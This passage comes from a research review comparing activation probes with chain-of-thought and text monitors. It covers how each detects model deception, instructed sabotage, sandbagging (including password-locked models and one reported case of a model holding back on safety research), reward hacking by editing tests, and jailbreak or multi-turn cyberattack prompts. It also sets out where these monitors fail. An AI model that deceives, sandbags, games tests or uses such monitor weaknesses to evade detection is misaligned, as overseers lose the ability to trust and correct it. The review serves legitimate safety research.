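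A probe trained on the same 100 examples had a higher F1 than either group of students or GPT-4.1 with all 100 examples in its prompt. This comparison is fairer than the one with GPT-4.1-nano, because the probe, GPT-4.1 and the first group of students all had the same labels. But it is very small, with only about 16 safe responses among the 60, so correctly identifying one more of them would raise a monitor's F1 by about 4 points.

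The linear probe's simplicity probably helped it here. In a separate test, it was still useful with as few as 50 training examples. A small neural network trained on the same activations overfitted when data was scarce and never identified the rarer class, so its F1 score was zero.

### Predicting before the reasoning ends

Chan and colleagues tested early prediction on s1.1-7B with chains of thought of up to 4,000 tokens, which averaged 239 sentences. After 20 sentences, a probe could predict whether the response the model gave up to 50 sentences later would be safe.

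The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of sentences read and sentences still to come. Probes that had read 30 to 40 sentences had an F1 of about 50 to 60 at predicting 50 sentences ahead, compared with 35 to 40 for those that had read five or fewer. The F1 of a probe trained on complete chains rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The researchers estimate that reliable prediction takes about half of the chain. The improvement levelled off sooner on the R1 distillations.

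The score of 50 before any reasoning shows that the probe gets much of its signal from the request. Models refuse some kinds of request more often than others, and a probe trained on a model's past responses can learn which. GPT-4.1-nano had no data on which requests s1.1-7B tends to refuse. A text classifier trained only on the requests and labels would show how much of the early signal comes from these refusal patterns.

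The model may also settle on its answer early and spend the remaining sentences elaborating. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. But being able to predict an answer early doesn't prove that the model has already settled on it. Someone who knows a judge's record can often predict a verdict before the hearing, even if the judge listens with an open mind.

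Changing the chain of thought tests this more directly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* takes 50 correct runs for each model and dataset, and either replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on that text. A developer could run this test on the cases a probe predicts early. If the answer stayed the same, stopping the model at the point of the prediction would lose little, because the rest of the reasoning was unlikely to change the answer.

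### Did a hint change the answer?

*Catching rationalization in the act*, by Mirtaheri and Belkin, compares probes with a text monitor on cases where a model receives a multiple-choice question with a hint and chooses the hinted option. The task is to separate "motivated" answers, which the hint caused, from "aligned" ones, which the model would have given anyway. The final answer cannot distinguish them because it is the hinted option in both cases.

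The monitored models were Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. Only Qwen is a reasoning model, although all three wrote a chain of thought before answering. The questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. The hints took three forms:

- an expert's suggestion
- an answer already written into the conversation as if the model had given it
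- an XML tag marking one option as correct

The prewritten answer changed the models' choices most often and the XML tag least often.

The probe was a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. It compares a new activation vector x with each training vector x′, using

similarity = exp(−√[(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)] / L),

and predicts the label from the labels of similar examples. The matrix M determines how much a difference in each direction counts, and L determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. After fitting a first predictor, the method measures which directions affect its output most, gives those more weight in M, and fits again. The researchers did this ten times and tried 18 settings for each probe.

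At the end of the reasoning, the probe had a higher AUC than GPT-5-nano at separating motivated from aligned answers. The gap was large for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. Before the reasoning began, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole chain of thought. The researchers also trained a version of the probe to distinguish motivated cases from all others, including those where the model later rejected the hint. Before the model had written anything, this version reached AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82 across models, datasets and hint types.

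Another of their probes, used to identify which option the hint had pointed to, suggests why the position matters. For Qwen, on general knowledge questions with an expert's suggestion, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model therefore seems to return to the hint as it prepares its answer, even when the text does not mention it. A probe on tokens from the middle of the reasoning could easily miss this. At the end of the reasoning, this kind of probe was less accurate for Llama than for the other two models, which may explain Llama's smaller gap.

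The comparison with GPT-5-nano still gives the probe an advantage. For the expert's suggestion and the XML tag, the researchers removed every case where the chain of thought contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", which are the cases a text monitor would find easiest. The results are good evidence that a probe can help when the text omits the hint, but they don't show which monitor would catch more motivated answers overall.

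GPT-5-nano was also a weak monitor to compare against. It had no labelled examples, and knowing the correct answers can help a monitor a great deal on this task. Suppose a model gets 75% of four-option questions right without a hint, and every hint to a different option is equally likely to change its answer. Its aligned answers would be wrong 25% of the time and its motivated answers 92% of the time, because most of the alternatives are wrong. A monitor that flagged wrong answers would have an AUC of 0.83 without reading the reasoning. Hints to the correct option may be more persuasive, which would reduce this figure. A stronger monitor could exploit the pattern better than GPT-5-nano, and the probe may have exploited it too if the activations reflect how plausible the answer is to the model.

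### Nine tasks chosen to be difficult

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe how much an answer's correctness can help a monitor. When the hints in their early tests could point to a wrong answer, language-model monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, so the researchers made the hints always correct. They wanted tasks that a GPT-5.2 monitor could not solve by reading the chain of thought, especially on data unlike the examples used to tune it, and they produced nine.

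Most of the tasks use chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, but one uses conversations with Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model. The labels mostly come from running the monitored model many times. For example, one task is to predict whether Qwen is about to stop reasoning, and a case counts as positive only if at least 45 of 50 continuations stop within 20 to 60 tokens.

The researchers compared GPT-5.2 with three probes. The first two, a linear probe and an attention probe, resemble those in earlier studies. The third passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It then applies a logistic regression to the features that best match the labels.

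They also included a word-frequency classifier, which uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). For each word in a trace, a standard version computes

weight = (number of times the word occurs in the trace) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of traces and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in all 1,000 traces gets a weight of zero, while one that occurs in 100 of them gets 2.3 for each use. A logistic regression learns which words go with which label. The classifier knows nothing about grammar or meaning, and it has no access to activations.

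The main score is recall multiplied by the share of negative cases that a monitor leaves unflagged. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. In the table, an arrow separates results on familiar data from those on unfamiliar data.

| Task | Probes | TF-IDF | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Qwen stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | AUC above 0.90 for all three on unfamiliar data | Far ahead of GPT-5.2 | AUC 0.60 to 0.62 → worse than chance |
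| Will Gemma use a command to delete itself? | Linear and SAE best, attention moderately above chance | Moderately above chance | Moderately above chance |
| Will Qwen later report higher or lower confidence than usual? | At most 0.48 → near zero | At most 0.48 → near zero | Weaker → near chance |
| Did the user's opinion change the answer? | Linear 0.81 → about chance | Smallest decline | 0.83 with a few examples → about chance |
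| Did a professor's hint change the answer? | Attention 0.60 → 0.67; linear 0.66 and SAE 0.63, both lower on unfamiliar data | 0.65 → 0.40 | 0.77 → 0.46 without examples |
| Is this answer unusual for Qwen? | Behind GPT-5.2 → mostly near chance | 0.25 → 0.24 | Ahead of the probes → mostly near chance |
| Is this chain unusually long for the question? | Attention level with GPT-5.2, others behind | Behind GPT-5.2 | Among the best |
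| How uncertain is Qwen partway through? (R²) | Attention 0.42 → −0.88; linear and SAE negative | 0.15 → negative | 0.25 → −1.64 without examples |

R² is the share of variation that a method explains, and a negative value means that the method does worse than guessing the average. The ninth task was to choose which sentences to keep when shortening a chain of thought. The researchers did not use probes or TF-IDF for this task, and no method did especially well.

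Probes and TF-IDF had a higher average than GPT-5.2 across the seven tasks with yes-or-no labels, but the researchers selected these tasks because GPT-5.2 did poorly on them. They acknowledge that most of the tasks don't resemble realistic uses, largely because language models already do well on realistic ones. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a shorter version with five tasks, likewise describes existing monitoring benchmarks as saturated. The results show that GPT-5.2 has weaknesses, but they don't measure how often those weaknesses would matter.

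Some of the largest differences also come from thresholds. In predicting whether Qwen was about to stop, GPT-5.2 classified 93% to 100% of the unfamiliar cases as positive, depending on whether it gave a score or a plain verdict, although only half the cases were positive. Changing its prompt did not remove this bias. In predicting Gemma's self-deletion, GPT-5.2 had a similar AUC to the probes, meaning it ranked the conversations about as well, and it did worse mainly because its threshold was wrong. These two tasks had only 58 and 100 test cases.

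### What the word counts imply

TF-IDF receives only the text, so when it beats GPT-5.2, the text must contain useful information that GPT-5.2 did not use. The probes' AUC of over 0.90 on whether Qwen was about to stop reasoning is therefore not evidence that the activations held information missing from the chain of thought. Qwen probably uses certain words more often in its last round of checking, and both TF-IDF and the probes could learn this from more than 46,000 labelled examples. The test set had equal numbers of positive and negative cases at each length, so the classifiers could not succeed just by recognising long chains.

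Ivanova and colleagues do not claim that probes or word counts are better than language models for monitoring, because they gave GPT-5.2 at most a handful of examples. As with Li and colleagues' probes for reasoning steps, a fairer comparison is with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

A text classifier that uses only word counts, such as TF-IDF, is a minimal baseline because it ignores word order. It cannot tell "I should not copy the answer, I should repair the function" from "I should copy the answer, I should not repair the function". If a probe beats TF-IDF, its advantage might come from information found only in the activations, or from information in the written reasoning that a fine-tuned language model would also pick up.

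Better prompts may not make up for the lack of training. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, apparently a later conference version of the nine-task work, reports that monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance, and neither did human reviewers. Bad wording is therefore a less likely reason for GPT-5.2's low scores. The text may still contain information that prompted monitors miss, because a prompt can hold only a few rules, while a trained classifier can combine weak evidence from thousands of words.

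A trained classifier may also be detecting something other than the behaviour it was trained to detect. On the task about the user's opinion, Ivanova and colleagues measured how uncertain Qwen was at each sentence by interrupting it and asking for an answer. This measure alone had an AUC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data, competitive with their best methods. Models are easier to sway when they are unsure, so a probe could score well by detecting uncertainty. It would then flag many honest answers to hard questions.

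The professor's hint provides the best evidence in the nine tasks that activations can offer an advantage. On familiar data, TF-IDF scored 0.65 and the linear probe 0.66, and GPT-5.2 beat both without labelled examples. On unfamiliar questions about everyday physical tasks, TF-IDF dropped to 0.40 and GPT-5.2 to 0.46, but the attention probe scored 0.67. The words that indicated deference to the professor evidently changed with the subject, but what the attention probe had learned still worked. The 1,196 unfamiliar chains of thought came from only 20 questions, so a few unusual questions could have affected the result. Fine-tuning a language model on the same chains and testing it on more questions would show whether the advantage comes from the activations.

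## Which catches more reward hacking, deception and deliberate underperformance?

Probes caught more than text monitors in most studies that ran both on the same misbehaviour, but most of those monitors read only the agent's actions or finished code. The clearest example of a probe beating a monitor that read the full chain of thought comes from AISI's work on deliberate underperformance, where the monitor's prompt was untuned and the main test had only 17 cases. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers had told or trained the model to misbehave.

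### Deception

Much of the work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They monitored Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. They trained one probe on simple true or false statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and tested it on more realistic scenarios, such as one where the model conceals its own insider trading. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

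Ordinary chats are easy to recognise as harmless, so the false positive rate could be much higher on honest conversations about insider trading. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) later reported that probes trained on such instructions often raise false alarms of this kind, flagging fiction and role-play as deceptive.

A high score for a probe also doesn't show what it adds to a text monitor. Parrack and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. They gave a text monitor the probe's scores and compared it with the same monitor without them:

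boost = performance with probe scores − performance without.

Suppose a text monitor catches 70 of 100 deceptive replies and a probe catches 75. If both catch the same 68, together they can find at most 77, so the probe adds little despite its higher recall. If they share only 50, together they can find up to 95. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both would need stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate the same.

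Parrack and colleagues found that adding a probe to a text monitor gave boosts they called weak but encouraging. This is a reason to use the two together, but it is weaker evidence for replacing the text monitor, because a probe could give a large boost and still miss most deception when used alone.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent comparison, gave reasoning agents ordinary computing tasks and told some of them to carry out a hidden side task as well. The largest agents were Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, all open-weight models. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged when each agent began the side task. Every step from then on counted as misbehaviour, while earlier steps and all steps by agents without a side task counted as harmless.

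The probes did not learn from examples of sabotage. Their training data consisted of about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. To apply these lie detectors to agents, the researchers inserted a question after every tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes", and took the difference:

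score = f(No) − f(Yes).

The answer "No" is true for an honest agent but a lie for one that has started on the side task. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything in the context that raises both equally.

The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference in recall at a 1% false positive rate was much larger. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor using Kimi K3. These rates are per step, not per run.

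Hollinsworth and colleagues did not give the text monitors the agents' reasoning, because they expect chains of thought to become less useful. Their result therefore cannot show whether a probe would beat a CoT monitor. The text monitors also lacked the system prompt, so the probes could have had an advantage if they were detecting the instruction to do the side task. The labels partly control for this, because a probe that detected only the instruction would also flag the harmless steps before the sabotage began.

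Two other details may have favoured the probes. On the longer runs, vague questions led to false alarms, so the researchers used one that specifically mentioned a hidden side task. The strongest available text monitors, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also did not get a fair test. They did worse than the best open-weight ones because the providers blocked some of the requests.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on deception that nobody had requested. They put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which are known to make false statements on such questions. The probes reached AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it was confident about. A text monitor with Haiku's knowledge would therefore have caught these falsehoods too, so the result shows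 an advantage only over text monitors that share the monitored model's censorship.

The deceptive agents that Zhang and colleagues studied were also put under pressure rather than told to lie. When the researchers counted omissions and evasive wording as deception, along with false claims, they caught 36% of deceptive runs, down from 57% at the same false positive rate. Probes trained to detect lies may be less useful against agents that mislead people without saying anything false.

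### Deliberate underperformance

AISI made the most direct comparison with a CoT monitor, reported in *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Cooney, 2025). The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which are not reasoning models but often wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers told the models to underperform and counted a case as sandbagging only if the model answered incorrectly with this instruction and correctly without it.

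The probe was the simplest kind from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on statements by "honest" and "dishonest" characters. The text monitor was first GPT-4o and later Claude Haiku, with a zero-shot prompt. Neither monitor was trained on labelled examples of sandbagging, so the usual advantage of a trained probe over an untrained text monitor was much smaller here.

In tests on the 8B model, mostly with multiple-choice questions, the probe did very well and the text monitor did poorly, especially on questions that were harder for the model. The monitor seemed to solve the easy questions itself and treat a wrong answer as a sign of sandbagging. That method fails when the monitor cannot solve the question, and it would also flag honest mistakes.

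The researchers then gave the 70B model hacking challenges in which it had to find a hidden string using a command line. It succeeded 46% of the time normally and 26% when told to underperform. The CoT monitor had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.97 for the probe when averaging over tokens and 0.99 when taking the maximum. With a threshold set on ordinary chats, the probe caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging runs (88%) and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. With so few sandbagging runs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 99%.

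The probe's false alarms were often understandable. For example, it gave high scores when the model, after many failed attempts, wrote code that the model probably expected to fail. It also reacted to mentions of a file described as "incorrectly redacted". These examples suggest that the probe partly detected incorrectness, which is common in honest work on difficult tasks.

The text monitor's low score may also be a poor measure of what a good CoT monitor could do. The team had not tried many prompts or given the monitor examples. They also hid the instruction to underperform from it, since that would have revealed the answer, but the activations on later tokens could still carry information about the instruction. In the comments on the post, a reader argued that the probe might be detecting this instruction rather than thinking about sandbagging. A team member replied that the probe was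 trained on unrelated statements and probably detected something like lying or wrongness, but accepted that the evidence for this was not strong.

The team partly addressed this problem by training models to underperform without being instructed to. The probe still worked well on a model trained to imitate instructed sandbagging when given a trigger phrase, but it did worse on models trained to imitate a weaker model's answers. Real sandbagging could resemble either case, so the results on instructed models are weak evidence about it.

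AISI later tested the methods against people trying to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on some tasks unless the input contained a password. The red team could use the password to confirm that each model was capable of better performance, which made the labels reliable. The other three models were harmless, but two had odd behaviours meant to cause false alarms.

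The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It thought each harmless model was over 90% likely to be sandbagging, but gave Cedar only a 25% chance. The monitors had detected different things:

| Model | Transcripts and prompting | Deception probes |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Nothing suspicious | Clearly higher scores on many tasks |
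| Oak (sandbagging) | Moderately suspicious | No useful signal |
| Three harmless models | Often suspicious | High scores on one model's double negatives, and on another because of poor calibration |

The probes would have helped the team catch Cedar, but the team didn't rely on them because it had no strong evidence that they were detecting deception and could not correct for the false alarms. This calibration problem was avoidable, because it disappeared in later analysis when the researchers used a larger and more varied set of ordinary chats.

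In a second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer greatly improved its performance, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the relevant task. Five models are too few to estimate either method's recall or false positive rate. The red team had also trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they could do it without planning it in their chain of thought, which put text monitors at a disadvantage.

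There is little evidence about spontaneous sandbagging. Bloom and Cooney's post also describes how AISI searched 2,700 agent runs from its tests of various models in early 2025. A monitor using Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 12 runs as possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all 12 to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 84% of sandbagging cases in a trial, but the models in that trial had been told to leave notes about their deliberate mistakes, so it could have missed subtler cases in the search. The sessions in which GPT-6 Astra held back on safety research would be a more useful test for both kinds of monitor, because the model had not been told to underperform.

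### Reward hacking

*HackTrace* gives the most detailed recall figures for reward hacking. Its probes read the activations of Qwen3-8B as the model wrote code without a long chain of thought. Jiang and colleagues compared them with several monitors that read the finished files. One was Qwen3-8B itself, with its reasoning switched off, which used the original problem and tests, along with the final files, to classify whether the submission took a shortcut. The others were classifiers trained on the same labels as the probes.

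The table gives recall for attempted shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. Jiang and colleagues set each threshold on half of the test problems and applied it to the other half. The last column covers only runs that passed the visible tests.

| Monitor | All runs | Tests the agent could edit | Tests it could not edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 68% | 6% | 99% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 83% | 66% | 94% |
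| Classifier using 22 features of the files | 75% | 93% | 88% |
| MultiMax probe | 92% | 71% | 100% |
| Probes and file features combined | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The probe caught far more than the prompted monitor overall, but so did the word-count classifier, so much of the probe's lead probably comes from its training labels. When the agent could not edit the tests, it took shortcuts by returning expected answers or treating test inputs as special cases, and the prompted monitor caught almost all of these. The monitor failed when the agent tampered with the tests. A stronger language model, or the same one after fine-tuning, might have detected how the edited test file differed from the original.

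The file features detected edited tests better than the probe did, but combining the two gave the best result in both settings. The features and the activations apparently failed on different runs, so combining them helped. Parrack and colleagues' measure is meant to detect this kind of gain.

Whether these runs show misbehaviour is debatable, because the main prompts told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only, the prompt also said that recognising the example inputs would count as success. Jiang and colleagues generated new runs without this permission. With read-only tests, the share of runs with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. The MultiMax probe caught 27 of the 37 shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of the honest runs.

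Removing "by any means necessary" from the prompt made little difference when the tests were editable. The agent took a shortcut in 19.5% of runs, although the prompt still said it could edit both files. The probe caught 82% of these shortcuts but flagged 3% of honest runs, three times the intended rate. These are some of the best results on reward hacking that nobody explicitly encouraged, but they cover only the probes, so they don't show whether a text monitor would have done better.

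*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) found a smaller difference in longer agent runs. It uses Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs in which agents work through a command line. Its detector uses a small network to turn each transcript into a vector, then applies a linear probe to that vector. Because the probe does not use the agent's own activations, it is closer to a surrogate probe or a trained text classifier than to an ordinary activation probe.

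The probe and a language-model judge both received sanitised transcripts. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.947 for the probe and 0.951 for the judge, but at a 5% false positive rate the probe caught 83% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%. Training on similar runs was enough for the probe to beat the judge at this threshold, even without access to the agent's activations.

Sometimes neither the actions nor the reasoning contains enough evidence to identify reward hacking. In a test described in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model received the task, the agent's transcript and the official result, and had to classify whether the agent had hacked the reward. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. The labels also drew on evidence the model lacked, such as the grader's source code and records of how the score was produced. A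 probe might detect an intention to cheat in such cases, but it could not show whether the attempt had affected the score.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao monitored activations during chain-of-thought reasoning and compared the results with GPT-4o's judgements of the models' outputs. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of reward hacks and ordinary examples, but trained the monitor using only the versions fine-tuned on no hacks or entirely on hacks. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels identified which version had produced each response, not whether the response contained a hack. The monitor could therefore learn to recognise the effects of fine-tuning, and GPT-4o's judgements of individual outputs don't directly test that.

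None of these reward-hacking studies compares an activation probe with a strong monitor that reads the complete reasoning. Other results make it quite plausible that a good CoT monitor would match or beat the probes when the model writes down its plan. Reading the reasoning as well as the actions added 35 points to the recall of Baker and colleagues' monitor. That is more than the probe's 24-point lead over prompted Qwen3-8B, and more than the best probe's lead over Kimi K3 in detecting sabotage. The models and tasks were different, though, so the figures cannot simply be added together.

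### The results together

The table leaves out results that had no text monitor for comparison. These include the clearest cases of uninstructed misbehaviour, which are political falsehoods and shortcuts taken without permission, so most of the comparisons below involve misbehaviour that models were instructed, permitted or trained to show. "Points" are percentage points of recall at the same false positive rate.

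| Behaviour and study | Monitored model | Winner | Margin | Type of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed sabotage (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-397B | Probe, over an action-only monitor | 25 to 28 points at 1% of steps | Language-model judge |
| Instructed sandbagging on hacking challenges (Bloom and Cooney) | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Probe, over a zero-shot CoT monitor | AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, against 0.74 | Correct normally, wrong when told to underperform |
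| Trained-in sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | Five fine-tuned models | No clear winner | Each method gave useful evidence on one of two sandbaggers | Performance with and without a password |
| Permitted shortcuts in code (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Probe, over a prompted monitor of the final files | 24 points at 1% | Language-model judge |
| The same, with editable tests only (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Classifier using file features, over the probe | 22 points at 1% | Language-model judge |
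| Reward hacking in terminal tasks (*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*) | Agents in Terminal-Wrench | Probe on a separate text encoder, over a language-model judge | 12 points at 5%, with nearly equal AUCs | Supplied with the benchmark |

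## Do probes still work on cases unlike their training data?

Probes have worked well on some unfamiliar cases and failed almost completely on others, depending largely on what was in their training data. The most thorough test is the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, which ran probes and language-model monitors on the same unfamiliar cases, as few studies of transfer do. It tested how well they detected requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts, not misbehaviour in reasoning traces.

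### Nine test sets

The probes' training data consisted of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks. They also labelled a set of harmless security questions that are easy to confuse with attacks, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

Most of the nine test sets differ from the training data by design. In the synthetic multi-turn attacks, the user starts with an ambiguous request and gradually makes it malicious. The long attacks hide a short harmful request at the start, at the end or in the middle of several code repositories. The jailbreaks apply known tricks to the short attacks, such as adding a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply. For the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a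 story, and an autorater checked that the model's response was still harmful.

Kramár and colleagues summarise the results as a weighted error,

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are the ones they used to set the probes' thresholds, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as missed attacks. The "selected" probe in the table is the one that applies attention within ten-token windows and keeps the highest result.

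| Test set | Linear mean probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
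| *Missed attacks* | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The selected probe and Flash both missed 8.6% of short attacks, which makes their results on other kinds of attack easy to compare. The probe did better than Flash on long prompts and jailbreaks, but Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks and stories as the probe. One likely reason is that many jailbreaks add text to the harmful request without removing it, so a probe that keeps its highest-scoring window can still find the request. A story can change nearly all of the wording, and a conversation can spread the request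 over several turns.

### Long prompts

Of the 231 long attacks, the linear mean probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe 7. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but according to its appendix, most of the long prompts reused requests from the training data and had to be left out. Given the sample size, the selected probe's true miss rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%.

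The exponential moving average probe uses the same weights as the mean probe but missed only 4 of the 231, so the mean probe failed because of its combining rule. A developer whose probe fails on long reasoning traces should try another combining rule before concluding that the activations lack the signal.

Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

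Text monitors can also do worse on long prompts. Flash Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the study, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Reasoning traces are rarely as long as these prompts, so the failures on traces might be less extreme. The study doesn't show at what length they would begin.

### Did a probe beat the language models?

In one variant of their selected probe, Kramár and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring token for each head. Its weighted error in their main results table is 2.50%, which is lower than Flash Lite's 3.71% but higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. The table therefore does not support their claim that this probe outperforms all the language models.

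The claim may come from an earlier draft, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, two other probes do best, at 0.87% and 0.88%, followed by Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. But the researchers could reset only the probes' thresholds for the new weights. The selected probe's new threshold also let through 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories, so few developers would want to use it.

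The error bars are too wide to rank the best monitors with confidence, and they measure different things for probes and Gemini monitors. For a probe, they show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and again picked the one that did best on validation data. For a Gemini monitor, they show the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts. The probes' results have that uncertainty too, but their error bars don't include it.

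The reported totals also don't match the table. Applying the stated weights once to each row gives 3.1% for Flash and a little over 4% for both Pro and the selected probe. The researchers must have combined the rows differently, perhaps by counting several sources of ordinary traffic separately. Flash does best either way. The study is good evidence that a well-designed probe can come close to a strong language model on unfamiliar prompts, but not that it can do better overall.

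### How a probe learns the wrong feature

Changing the combining rule will not help if the probe has learned to detect the wrong thing. Suppose a developer trains a probe on 1,000 cheating traces and 1,000 honest ones. Of the cheating traces, 900 come from benchmark A and 100 from benchmark B, while the honest traces have the opposite mix. A probe that only recognises the benchmark will be right 90% of the time, including on held-out traces with the same mix. The same probe will do no better than guessing on new data where cheating is equally common in both benchmarks.

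Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) differently. They took 250 questions of each type, using a different benchmark for each. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, a linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type with 100% accuracy. But the activations came from the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, and a probe that only recognised the benchmark would have scored just as well.

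The researchers then predicted each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction from the vector. The probe's accuracy on what remained fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the task.

That conclusion is too strong. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so subtracting everything the benchmark predicts makes the three groups' average activations almost identical. This would remove a real difference in reasoning as thoroughly as a difference in format, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have removed some genuine signal. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy on such data is no evidence that a probe detects reasoning.

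In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that probes can learn the wrong feature, because they changed format and content separately. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, again without reasoning traces. The probes had an accuracy of about 99% or higher on prompts from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

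One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in an unfamiliar dataset and none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because one low enough to catch the harmful prompts would still have flagged at least 10% of the harmless ones. Most HarmBench prompts are instructions, and the probe may have learned to treat instructions as harmless because its harmless training prompts were mostly instructions and its harmful ones mostly questions.

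In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions of HarmBench and AdvBench to change their structure, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

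Probes for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) appear to have a similar weakness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies a prompt's context separately from its format. Probes trained in the usual way responded mostly to the format and stopped working when the researchers gave one kind of prompt the other's format.

### Controls that can expose a shortcut

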